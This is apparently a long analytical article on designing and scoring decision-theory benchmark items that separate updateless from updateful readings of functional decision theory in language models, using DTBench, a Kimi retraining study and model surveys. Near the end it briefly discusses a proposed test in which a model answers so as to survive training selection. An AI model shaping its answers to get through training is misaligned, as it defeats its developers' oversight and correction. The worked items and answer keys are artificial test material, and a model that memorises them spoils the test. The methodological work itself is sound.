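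Questions with missing information can also be useful test items. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes decision problems in which researchers replaced a necessary utility with irrelevant text to test whether models could tell missing information from extra detail. A decision theory test could similarly replace the predictor's accuracy with a sentence about the colour of the boxes. The correct answer would then be "Not enough information", and models couldn't infer this from the question's length.

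A second person should label the problem from its text alone, without seeing the first person's answers. If the two disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the text may omit something that one of them assumed. Sometimes the theory is too vague to apply. A commenter under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum post about a language model, mentions cases where they are unsure what FDT would do. A designer who is unsure should record that instead of guessing.

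### A draw between two files

In a new problem, a forecaster predicts whether an agent would pay 20 credits if she opened a file and read "A". It is right 95% of the time, both for agents who would pay and for those who would refuse. A fair draw then picks file A or file B.

If the draw picks A, the forecaster asks the agent for 20 credits. If it picks B, she receives 300 credits, provided the forecaster predicted that she would pay on reading "A". She knew all of this beforehand. She cares only about how many credits she ends up with and will never meet the forecaster again. She opens her file and reads "A". Should she pay?

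The forecast is about her response to a particular observation, and the draw alone determines which file she opens. Her prior is the one she held before the draw, when each file had a probability of one half. By that prior, the two possible responses have these values:

- Paying is worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 0.95 × 300 = 132.5 credits.
- Refusing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 300 = 7.5 credits.

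The updateless answer is therefore to pay. Once she treats "A" as settled, paying is worth −20 and refusing is worth 0. The draw doesn't depend on her response, so she should refuse under both updateful rules, as well as under CDT and EDT. The problem is counterfactual mugging with different numbers.

A designer should also check how far the numbers could change without changing an answer. The updateless agent pays if the forecaster's accuracy is above about 53.3%. At 95% accuracy, she would pay any amount up to 270 credits. A slight misreading of the problem or a small arithmetic error should therefore not change the updateless answer.

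### Letting the forecast decide what she sees

Now suppose there is no draw. The agent receives 300 credits only if the forecaster predicts that she will hand back 20 of them afterwards. The forecaster is still right 95% of the time about both kinds of agent. She has received the 300 credits and has to decide whether to hand back 20 or keep them all.

Before the credits arrive, a disposition to hand back 20 is worth 0.95 × 280 = 266 credits, and a disposition to keep everything is worth 0.05 × 300 = 15. After they arrive, handing back 20 leaves her with 280, and keeping everything leaves her with 300. An updateless agent hands back the 20 credits, while CDT agents, EDT agents and agents who follow the intervene-then-condition rule keep them.

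The label for the update-then-intervene rule can't simply be copied from one version to the other, even though both use the same sums and the same accuracy. The arrival of the credits now depends on the agent's response, so when she imagines responding differently, she also recalculates whether they would have arrived.

As in transparent Newcomb, her answer depends on how likely she thought she was to give up the money. Let *p* be her prior probability of handing back 20 credits, and suppose that a mistaken forecaster predicts the opposite of what she would do. She hands them back if

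0.95*p* × 280 > 0.05(1 − *p*) × 300

The left side comes from the case where the forecaster was right, and the right side from the case where it was wrong. The condition holds when *p* is above about 5.3%.

If the forecaster instead reads the agent correctly 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin, it is still 95% accurate, but the threshold for *p* falls to about 0.4%. The table shows her expected credits from each option under this rule.

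| Prior probability of handing back 20 | Mistakes reverse the prediction: hand back / keep | Mistakes come from a coin toss: hand back / keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 266 / 15 | 280 / 30 |
| 2% | 78 / 216 | 280 / 221 |

The problem as written therefore has no defined answer under the update-then-intervene rule. The author can repair it by adding that the agent had thought she was equally likely to hand back the 20 credits or keep them. She then hands them back whichever kind of mistake the forecaster makes. If the author instead set the probability at 2%, the author would also have to say how the mistakes arise.

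With a perfect forecaster, the update-then-intervene rule would no longer need this sentence. But the intervene-then-condition rule would have no cases from which to calculate the value of keeping everything, as in transparent Newcomb. An author who wants both updateful rules to give an answer without a special convention should therefore use a fallible forecaster and state the agent's prior.

### Replacing the draw with a digit of pi

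Suppose a digit of pi replaces the draw in the version with two files. The agent gets file A if the digit is even and file B if it is odd. The forecaster makes its prediction before anyone has worked out the digit. The agent again reads "A" and decides whether to pay 20 credits.

She still refuses under both updateful rules. She doesn't have to calculate the digit herself, because she learns from the file that it is even, and her response can't make it odd.

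The updateless answer depends on *q*, her prior probability that the digit is odd. Paying is worth 305*q* − 20 and refusing is worth 15*q*, so paying is better when *q* is above 2/29, or about 6.9%.

| What her prior takes into account | Prior probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying / refusing | Updateless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 50% | 132.5 / 7.5 | Pay |
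| A rough check that favours "even" | 10% | 10.5 / 1.5 | Pay |
| A better check that favours "even" | 5% | −4.75 / 0.75 | Refuse |
| The digit itself | 0% | −20 / 0 | Refuse |

The label should be "pay" only if the problem specifies a prior from before the agent calculates the digit. Describing the digit as "uncomputed" isn't enough to determine which row applies, because she might calculate it before she values her options. If the prior already includes the digit, the agent refuses under all three rules, so the problem no longer distinguishes between them. If the author doesn't specify which prior to use, the updateless answer is undefined.

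The author should also distinguish what the agent knows from what the person or model taking the test knows. A language model may remember the tenth digit of pi or be able to run a program that calculates the ten-thousandth. This doesn't matter if the question asks about a fictional agent and states her prior, but it can if the question asks what the model itself would do, because the model's own knowledge may then be part of the problem.

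An author who isn't particularly interested in mathematical uncertainty should use an ordinary draw. An author who wants to test it could write two versions, one with a prior from before the calculation and one with a prior from after it. A model that applies the updateless rule correctly should pay in the first version and refuse in the second.

These are the labels for the versions worked out so far:

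| Version | Updateless | Intervene-then-condition | Update-then-intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair draw, reads "A" | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Credits arrive after a 95% accurate forecast | Hand back | Keep | Undefined, but hand back if her prior of doing so was 50% |
| Credits arrive after a perfect forecast | Hand back | Undefined without a convention | Hand back, unless she had been certain she would keep them |
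| Digit of pi, prior from before any calculation | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Digit of pi, prior that includes the digit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### Four ways to score a splitting item

The simplest policy is to choose one reading and mark every other answer wrong. This is fair if the question tells people which reading to use. If the question asks only what the agent should do, the score measures agreement with the designer's chosen reading as well as skill. Someone who refuses to pay after seeing "A" loses a mark under an updateless answer key even if she correctly applied another reading.

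A designer can instead keep one answer key for each reading and compare every answer with all of them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note about retraining a language model, does something similar with DTBench's 130 attitude questions. It scores each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither, which preserves more information than a single mark.

Answer keys for EDT and CDT can't identify updateless answers. Both theories recommend taking both boxes in transparent Newcomb when the million is visible, so taking one box would be labelled "neither", as would any answer that fits no theory. A designer who wants to study updating needs separate keys for updateless FDT and each updateful rule.

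If two readings have separate answer keys and disagree about a question with two options, every answer matches one of the keys, even a guess. Over 20 such questions, someone who guesses will match each key about 10 times, and someone who matches one key 14 times must match the other 6 times. The designer therefore can't tell whether a person is following a reading without also looking for a consistent pattern in the answers.

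The two file problems can provide such a pattern. Suppose the version in which credits arrive includes the sentence about a 50% prior. A person can then give four combinations of answers:

| Reads "A" after the draw | Has received 300 credits | Rules that fit both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hand back | Updateless FDT |
| Refuse | Hand back | Update-then-intervene |
| Refuse | Keep | Intervene-then-condition, CDT and EDT |
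| Pay | Keep | None of these |

Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of giving the combination that fits no rule. Further pairs of this kind would expose more guessers. Ordinary Newcomb would separate CDT from the other two rules in the third row, since only CDT takes both boxes in that problem.

The designer can also add a control question on which all the readings agree. If the forecaster in the draw problem is only 50% accurate, it pays out equally often to payers and refusers. The expected value beforehand is then 65 credits for paying and 75 for refusing, so even an updateless agent refuses. Someone who still pays may have recognised the story of counterfactual mugging without doing the calculation.

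Another policy is to ask what a named theory recommends. The draw problem might end: "The agent follows functional decision theory as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, and does not revise her probabilities on reading 'A'. What does she do?" The answer is "pay". To test the intervene-then-condition rule, the question could instead say that the agent sets her response, discards the cases in which she would not have read "A", and compares those that remain. The answer is then "refuse".

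Specifying the decision rule in the question turns a splitting item into a capability question with a checkable answer. But a detailed description of the rule may give the answer away, so that the question mostly tests whether the respondent can follow instructions. The answer also doesn't show what the respondent would recommend if no theory were named. A model could calculate both answers correctly and still favour either one when asked for its own advice.

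The last policy is to exclude splitting items from the score. DTBench excludes all its attitude questions, though Epoch AI's data export still records how often a model's answers to them match EDT. Exclusion avoids penalising people for using a different reading, but it removes the only questions that could show which reading they use. Ordinary Newcomb and the copies' dilemma can't replace them, because the readings agree on both.

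In the comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commenter looked at the 15 DTBench attitude questions on which the model hadn't fully agreed with the EDT answer. The commenter judged that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, and that ordinary EDT differs from the other two theories on the remaining 2. Only on those 2 questions could an answer that disagrees with EDT follow from updateless reasoning. If they were excluded, a designer would learn nothing from this group about whether the model updates.

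If designers exclude questions, they should decide which ones before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep the questions on which a favoured model did well. They can still publish the excluded questions with their labels, so that others can score them differently.

Some uses of splitting items don't need an answer key. Kundu and colleagues drew 150 questions from the set and measured how often two models gave the same answer. This agreement shows how similar the models are, but not whether either is right. Another approach is to grade the reasoning. Cooper and colleagues describe a separate benchmark, LMCA, in which models judge 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts and researchers compare the models' ratings with those of human experts. The benchmark focuses on arguments because final answers to conceptual questions are hard to verify. For the draw problem,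 a grader could accept either "pay" or "refuse" but deduct marks for arguing that paying now would change the draw.

The best policy depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to test whether a model can apply a theory, the question should name the rule and supply every number the rule needs. If the aim is to learn what a model recommends by default, the question should name no theory, and the designer should include control questions and a separate answer key for each reading. A single key is suitable only when the question specifies which reading it tests. It is best to exclude problems whose wording the author can't fix, such as a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi with no stated prior.

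## What do scores on such items show about a language model?

A score on splitting items shows how often a model's answers match one answer key. A designer has to compare the model's answers across different kinds of problem to find out which reading of FDT they follow. Existing tests contain few problems that allow this comparison, so they show very little about whether models update, though they show a good deal about whether models favour CDT.

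### One set of answers, three scores

Suppose a test has 20 questions with two options each. All the readings agree on 8. Another 6 resemble transparent Newcomb. In these, the agent sees a full box, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent had thought she was equally likely to take one box or two. The remaining 6 resemble counterfactual mugging, with a fair coin that has landed tails.

A model gets the 8 shared questions right, takes one box whenever the box is full, and refuses to pay after tails. It scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, on the updateless key, with marks for the shared questions and the full-box questions. It also scores 70% on the intervene-then-condition key, with marks for the shared questions and the mugging questions. It scores 100% on the update-then-intervene key.

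The table lists the score for every consistent pattern of answers, and the average score for a model that always gives the shared answers but picks the rest at random.

| Answers to the 12 splitting items | Updateless key | Intervene-then-condition key | Update-then-intervene key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box and pay | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| One-box and refuse | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Two-box and refuse | 40% | 100% | 70% |
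| Two-box and pay | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Guesses | 70% on average | 70% on average | 70% on average |

The first and third models are equally competent, but one scores 60 points higher than the other under the updateless key and lower under the intervene-then-condition key. A score of 70% under the updateless key could come from a model that follows the update-then-intervene rule perfectly, one whose answers fit no rule, or one that is guessing.

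The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a company retrains the one-box-and-refuse model and it begins to pay after tails, its updateless score rises from 70% to 100% and its update-then-intervene score falls from 100% to 70%. Someone who saw only the updateless score might report that the model had become better at decision theory, even though its score on the 8 shared questions had not changed.

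The scores also depend on the mix of questions. With 10 full-box questions and 2 mugging questions instead of 6 of each, the one-box-and-refuse model would score 90% on the updateless key and 50% on the intervene-then-condition key. It would look nearly updateless even though it never pays after tails.

### How far one answer shifts the odds

Real models make mistakes, so a single answer can't prove that a model follows a particular reading. Suppose a model gives the answer its reading recommends 90% of the time, and that it sees a full box and takes only that box. An updateless model would do this 90% of the time, while a model that follows the intervene-then-condition rule would do it only by mistake, 10% of the time. The answer therefore multiplies the odds of the updateless reading over the other by 9.

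On a question where both readings recommend the same option, the model's answer has the same probability under each reading, 0.9 if it chooses that option and 0.1 if it doesn't. The odds between the readings therefore stay the same, however many such questions the model answers.

If the slips are independent, the shifts in the odds multiply. Six refused muggings shift the odds by a factor of 9⁶, or 531,441, in favour of the update-then-intervene reading over the updateless one. But the model that one-boxes and refuses leaves the odds between the updateless and intervene-then-condition readings exactly even, because its six full-box answers favour the updateless reading as strongly as its six refusals favour the other.

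Comparing only two readings can mislead a designer. Suppose a model takes one box in all six full-box problems, pays in one mugging and refuses in five. Seven of its answers fit the updateless reading and five fit intervene-then-condition, so the odds favour the updateless reading over intervene-then-condition by 9², or 81 to 1. But update-then-intervene fits 11 of the 12 answers, so the odds favour it over the updateless reading by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

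The shared questions still help a designer estimate how often the model slips. With a slip rate of 2%, each splitting item shifts the odds by 49 to 1. With a rate of 20%, it shifts them by 4 to 1, and if the model is right half the time on two-option questions, its answers give no information. Eight questions allow only a rough estimate, because a model that slips 20% of the time would still get all eight right about one time in six.

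The weakest assumption here is that the six answers are independent. If all six muggings are the same story with different names, a model that misreads the story once will probably misread it six times. In the worst case, six answers provide no more evidence than one, and the odds shift by a factor of 9 instead of about half a million. Varying the stories and numbers is therefore more useful than adding copies of one problem.

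### Capability and dislike of CDT

The best models now make very few mistakes on DTBench's capability questions. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Epoch AI takes its DTBench figures from the same leaderboard, so its chart isn't a second measurement. On Cooper and colleagues' separate test of judging conceptual arguments, even the best models remain well below the estimated ceiling.

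A model with a capability score of 98% can nearly always work out the answer when a question has one. So if it takes two boxes in an attitude question, a failure to do the calculation is unlikely to be the reason. But the capability score doesn't show which answer the model would favour.

The DTBench team has also compared capability with attitudes. The correlation between a model's capability score and its preference against CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Squaring these figures shows that a linear fit on capability would account for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models and 30% among OpenAI's. Across all the models tested, the correlation is 0.80, and it falls only to 0.78 when Anthropic's models are excluded.

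The figures for Anthropic's flagship models can't establish that models reject CDT because they understand decision theory better, since these models' attitudes are just as closely correlated with their release dates. Newer models differ from older ones in their training data and methods as well as in ability. People who discussed the result suggested that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on FDT appeared, or that other companies train their models on Claude's output. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

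Fewer slips among stronger models could also produce a rising line. Suppose every model favours EDT's answer on every question, but the weakest slips 30% of the time and the strongest 2%. On two-option questions, the weakest would then give EDT's answer 70% of the time and the strongest 98%. The original DTBench study tested this explanation by pairing attitude questions with capability questions about the same scenario. It found that a model's general capability still predicted its attitudes after controlling for how well it understood the scenario. Slips therefore don't seem to explain the whole trend.

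Even if greater capability does lead models away from CDT, the trend doesn't show which theory they move toward. The DTBench team notes that EDT mostly gives the same answers as FDT or UDT on its questions. In the comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the dataset's authors adds that the graph is about as consistent with a link between capability and FDT as with one between capability and EDT. Only a few questions, such as versions of Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, distinguish ordinary EDT from updateless theories.

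Those few questions have little effect on the total. Suppose there were 5 of them among the 130 attitude questions and the theories agreed on the rest. A perfectly consistent updateless model would still match EDT's answers 96% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfectly consistent EDT model. A few inconsistent answers could easily hide that difference.

### One-boxing scored as "neither"

The four-label scale from the previous section (EDT only, CDT only, both or neither) works well for ordinary Newcomb, where the two theories disagree. In transparent Newcomb, one-boxing gets the label "neither", because EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes when the million is visible.

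The table below applies the scale to each reading of FDT. The example is an agent in transparent Newcomb who had thought one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely.

| Problem | Updateless FDT | Intervene-then-condition | Update-then-intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Newcomb | EDT only | EDT only | EDT only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | EDT only | EDT only | EDT only |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | Neither | Both | Neither |
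| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Neither | Both | Both |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | CDT only | EDT only | CDT only |

A consistently updateless model therefore appears to switch between theories. It looks like an EDT model in ordinary Newcomb, a CDT model when it refuses to pay the blackmailer, and a confused model when it leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million. If training made an EDT model updateless, its agreement with EDT would fall from all five of these problems to two, and its agreement with CDT would fall from two to one. But it would now give one answer labelled "CDT only", when it gave none before, even though its reasoning would be no closer to a CDT agent's.

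The labels alone don't distinguish updateless one-boxing from an answer that no theory supports, such as leaving both boxes, so a designer needs to keep the original answers to tell them apart later.

Claude Opus 4.7's answers show how hard it is to draw conclusions from a few items that split the theories. Cooper sorted 17 attitude questions on which Opus did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and the updateless theories agree on 13 of them, 2 depend on updating, one was unclear, and one referred to EDT by name. An earlier count from a single run found 8 disagreements, 2 of which also depended on updating, such as XOR blackmail.

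Without the total number of splitting items, we can't tell whether Opus's two updateless answers support the updateless reading or ordinary EDT. The breakdown lists only the questions on which Opus departed from EDT, so it omits any splitting items on which Opus agreed with EDT. With a 10% slip rate, two updateless answers out of two would favour the updateless reading by 81 to 1. Two out of six would favour ordinary EDT by the same ratio, because the other four answers would count against updatelessness.

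Some attitude questions measure something besides decision theory. Cooper left a group of these "confounded" questions out of the count of 17. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent whose behaviour is closer to CDT than to EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but an EDT supporter might also think the assistant has no duty to warn. According to Cooper, Anthropic's published graph probably includes these questions, which would make Opus look less favourable to EDT than it is.

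In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Yudkowsky suggests looking for FDT in patterns of answers to the classic problems. A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem agrees with FDT on both, while on the usual analysis CDT and EDT each agree with only one of its answers. This pattern could help distinguish FDT from CDT and EDT, although DTBench has very few smoking lesion problems because supporters of EDT dispute that their theory forbids smoking. The pattern can't distinguish the updateless reading of FDT from the updateful one, because neither problem gives the agent an observation to update on.

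### Retraining Kimi K2.6

In August 2026, researchers tested whether training could make a model more favourable to CDT. They gave Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 32 prompts that each described a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. The stories involved things such as fishing boats, haikus and rival climbers. Kimi reliably recognised the set-up, even though none of the prompts contained words such as "defect", "twin" or "Newcomb".

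If both players cooperated, they got 1 point each, and if both defected, they got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points, or 10 in some prompts, and the cooperator lost 1. Kimi produced 16 attempts at each prompt. The researchers graded each attempt by the points it would average against the other attempts in its group, then made attempts that beat the group average more likely in future.

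This rewards defection even when nearly every attempt cooperates. Suppose 90% of a large group of attempts cooperate and the temptation is 2 points. A cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points and a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the whole group averages 0.9. Training therefore strengthens the reasoning that led to defection, so over time more attempts defect and the group average falls towards zero.

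After Kimi had gone through 70 rounds of training, the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also gave it DTBench's 130 attitude questions. Its answer moved from "EDT only" to "CDT only" on 24 of them and the other way on 2. If each of those 26 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this favourable to CDT would be about 1 in 190,000.

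The shift extended well beyond the kind of problem used in training. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others do too) and 3 were abstract. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply lost the ability to work out what each theory recommends.

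This is good evidence that training on behaviour can change a model's stated views, but it comes from one model, and the researchers designed the training to produce the effect with as few resources as possible. They don't know how large the effect would be in the more varied training that companies use.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about updating. Neither player in these dilemmas sees anything that depends on her choice, so all three readings of FDT recommend cooperating with an exact copy. On the four-label scale, a change in how Kimi treats a visible million would appear as a move between "both" and "neither", and the researchers describe no such move. A switch from paying to refusing in XOR blackmail would count towards the 24, but it would be a move towards updateless FDT as well as CDT.

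After training, Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi answered "yes" in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it never answered "yes", before or after training. LessWrong's users typically favour cooperation there, so the two questions are nearly equivalent.

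### Does naming FDT reveal a reading?

For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct. Each model named FDT in all 100 of its samples, though Fable often added that it preferred the broader family of theories developed on LessWrong.

A score of 100 out of 100 means the true rate for that prompt is very probably above 97%. It doesn't show which reading of FDT the model uses, because "FDT" can refer to the published updateless theory or, more loosely, to any rule that sets the logical node. A model that followed the intervene-then-condition rule could give the same answer every time. Repeating one ambiguous question 100 times measures how stable the answer is, but doesn't provide 100 separate pieces of evidence about the reading.

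A model's answer might still be weak evidence for the updateless reading, since FDT's published equations are updateless and the model could have learned them. But people who favour FDT disagree about what it recommends even in problems without observations. For example, one reader of the Kimi experiment generally preferred FDT but thought it should probably recommend defecting in that training set-up.

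A model's recommendation can also conflict with the theory it says it favours. PhilBench, a test of models' philosophical positions, includes Newcomb's problem. Claude Fable takes two boxes under the default wording, but one box when the prompt tells it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position, so one sentence in a prompt can reverse a recommendation. Every reading of FDT recommends taking one box in ordinary Newcomb, so a model that names FDT as its favourite theory should take one box under either wording. The two tests used different prompts, and perhaps different versions of Fable, so they don't prove that a single model contradicts itself.

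PhilBench's creator takes the result as a sign that models partly defer to philosophers. Deference would favour two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of 1,071 philosophers endorsed two boxes and 31% endorsed one. Among 48 specialists in decision theory, the figures were 73% and 21%. A model might therefore take two boxes because it is predicting what experts would say. Most philosophers who favour two boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem would presumably also take both when they can see the million, so predicting their answers could make a model look updateful.

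Other surveys found more one-boxing. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked leading models, with web search switched off, whether they would take one box or two, and all of them chose one. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, also chose one box.

In the 2026 test, the tester also asked whether the models would change their answer if box B could contain only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01. At that accuracy, CDT, EDT and every reading of FDT recommend two boxes. One-boxing has the higher expected value only if the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate.

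Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched. The others could defend one-boxing if they assumed a perfect predictor, but Grok 4 calculated that one box would yield roughly $990 and two would yield $1,010, and still took one. Its answer looks more like a habit of one-boxing than an application of FDT. A model with the same habit might also take one box in transparent Newcomb, and a designer would then mistake the habit for updatelessness. But these were single conversations, and the tester noted that the wording may have influenced the answers.

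Agreement between models may add little evidence. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of models the questions from the 2020 survey of philosophers. The models often agreed on questions that divide philosophers. If that is because they learned from similar text, seven models that all take one box may provide little more evidence than one.

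### What models do in a game

A test can measure which theory a model states, what it recommends to a fictional agent, or how it behaves when its choice affects its own payoff. A test of one doesn't automatically measure the others.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at 80% similarity, but it never cooperated at 100% similarity.

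The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. Some, such as GPT-5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice they could not influence, as a CDT agent would. Others treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would choose the same action, and used it to calculate an expected payoff. Their cooperation mostly reflected concern for their own points, since they seldom mentioned the total for both players.

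Defecting against a copy doesn't prove that a model follows CDT, though. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can choose differently. Take the version of the game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose a model treats both copies as having the same unknown probability of cooperating, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. It should then assign probability 2/3 to its copy cooperating if it finds itself cooperating, and 1/3 if it finds itself defecting.

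- Cooperating is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of a point.
- Defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of a point.

An EDT model with these beliefs therefore defects, like a CDT model. It would cooperate if it were sure the two copies would act alike. A designer who wants to distinguish the two theories should state how closely the copies' choices match, not only that they are copies.

Kundu and colleagues' games can't distinguish between the updateless and updateful readings of FDT. The similarity score is information about the other player, but the model's choice doesn't affect which score it sees, and its payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different score. Updating on the score therefore doesn't lower the model's expected payoff.

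### The missing tests

No published test seems to be devoted to whether language models pay in counterfactual mugging or take only one box after seeing that it is full. DTBench has a few such questions but no separate score for them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes several tests of how a model reasons about copies, simulations and selection, including one it calls counterfactual mugging, but reports no results for them.

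That proposal also differs from the standard problem. The tester would tell the model that training will select only models that give a low-value answer to a particular question, and then ask the question. If selection happens after the answer, a CDT model with the goal of surviving training already has an ordinary reason to comply. The model has not observed an unfavorable outcome, as the agent in counterfactual mugging does when the coin lands tails, so a low-value answer would not be a sign of updatelessness.

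The DTBench team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately from the choice between EDT and CDT. A team member explains in the comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that this mostly requires new questions on which EDT and UDT disagree, because adding FDT labels to the existing questions would change little. The team is unlikely to try to separate FDT from updateless EDT, since it is hard to write a case where everyone agrees that the two differ.

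A test of behaviour could go further than new questions, because a tester can run a language model in advance and so build a real predictor. For the draw between two files in the previous section, the tester first runs the model on a message saying that it has read "A" and owes 20 credits, and records whether it pays. The tester then draws a file. If the file is A, the model receives the same message for real. If the file is B, the model receives 300 credits, provided that it paid in the first run.

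But this design has a flaw, because a model that reads "A" can't tell whether it is in the forecasting run or the real one. Every trial has one forecasting run, but only half the trials have a real run with file A, so two-thirds of the runs that show "A" are forecasts. Suppose the model cares about the credits it ends up with in the real game. Paying in the forecasting run then earns it 300 credits half the time, or 150 on average, while paying in the real run costs it 20.

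Paying is then worth 2/3 × 150 − 1/3 × 20, or about 93 credits. Even a CDT model would pay, for the same reason Neal gives for one-boxing against a predictor who simulates the chooser.

The tester can avoid this by forecasting from the model's answers to other problems, so that only the real run ever shows "A". The tester should also tell the model that the forecast is made this way. This forecast would be less accurate than one from a full rehearsal, but an updateless model in this problem should pay whenever its accuracy is above about 53.3%.

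Testing a full-box problem this way also creates a sampling problem. Suppose 100 models would hand back 20 of the 300 credits and 100 would keep them all, and the forecaster is right about 95% of each group. Then 95 of the first group and 5 of the second receive the credits. Among the models that face the choice, 95% hand back 20 credits, although half of all the models would have kept everything. The tester would have to report results for all 200 models and ask those that received nothing what they would have done.
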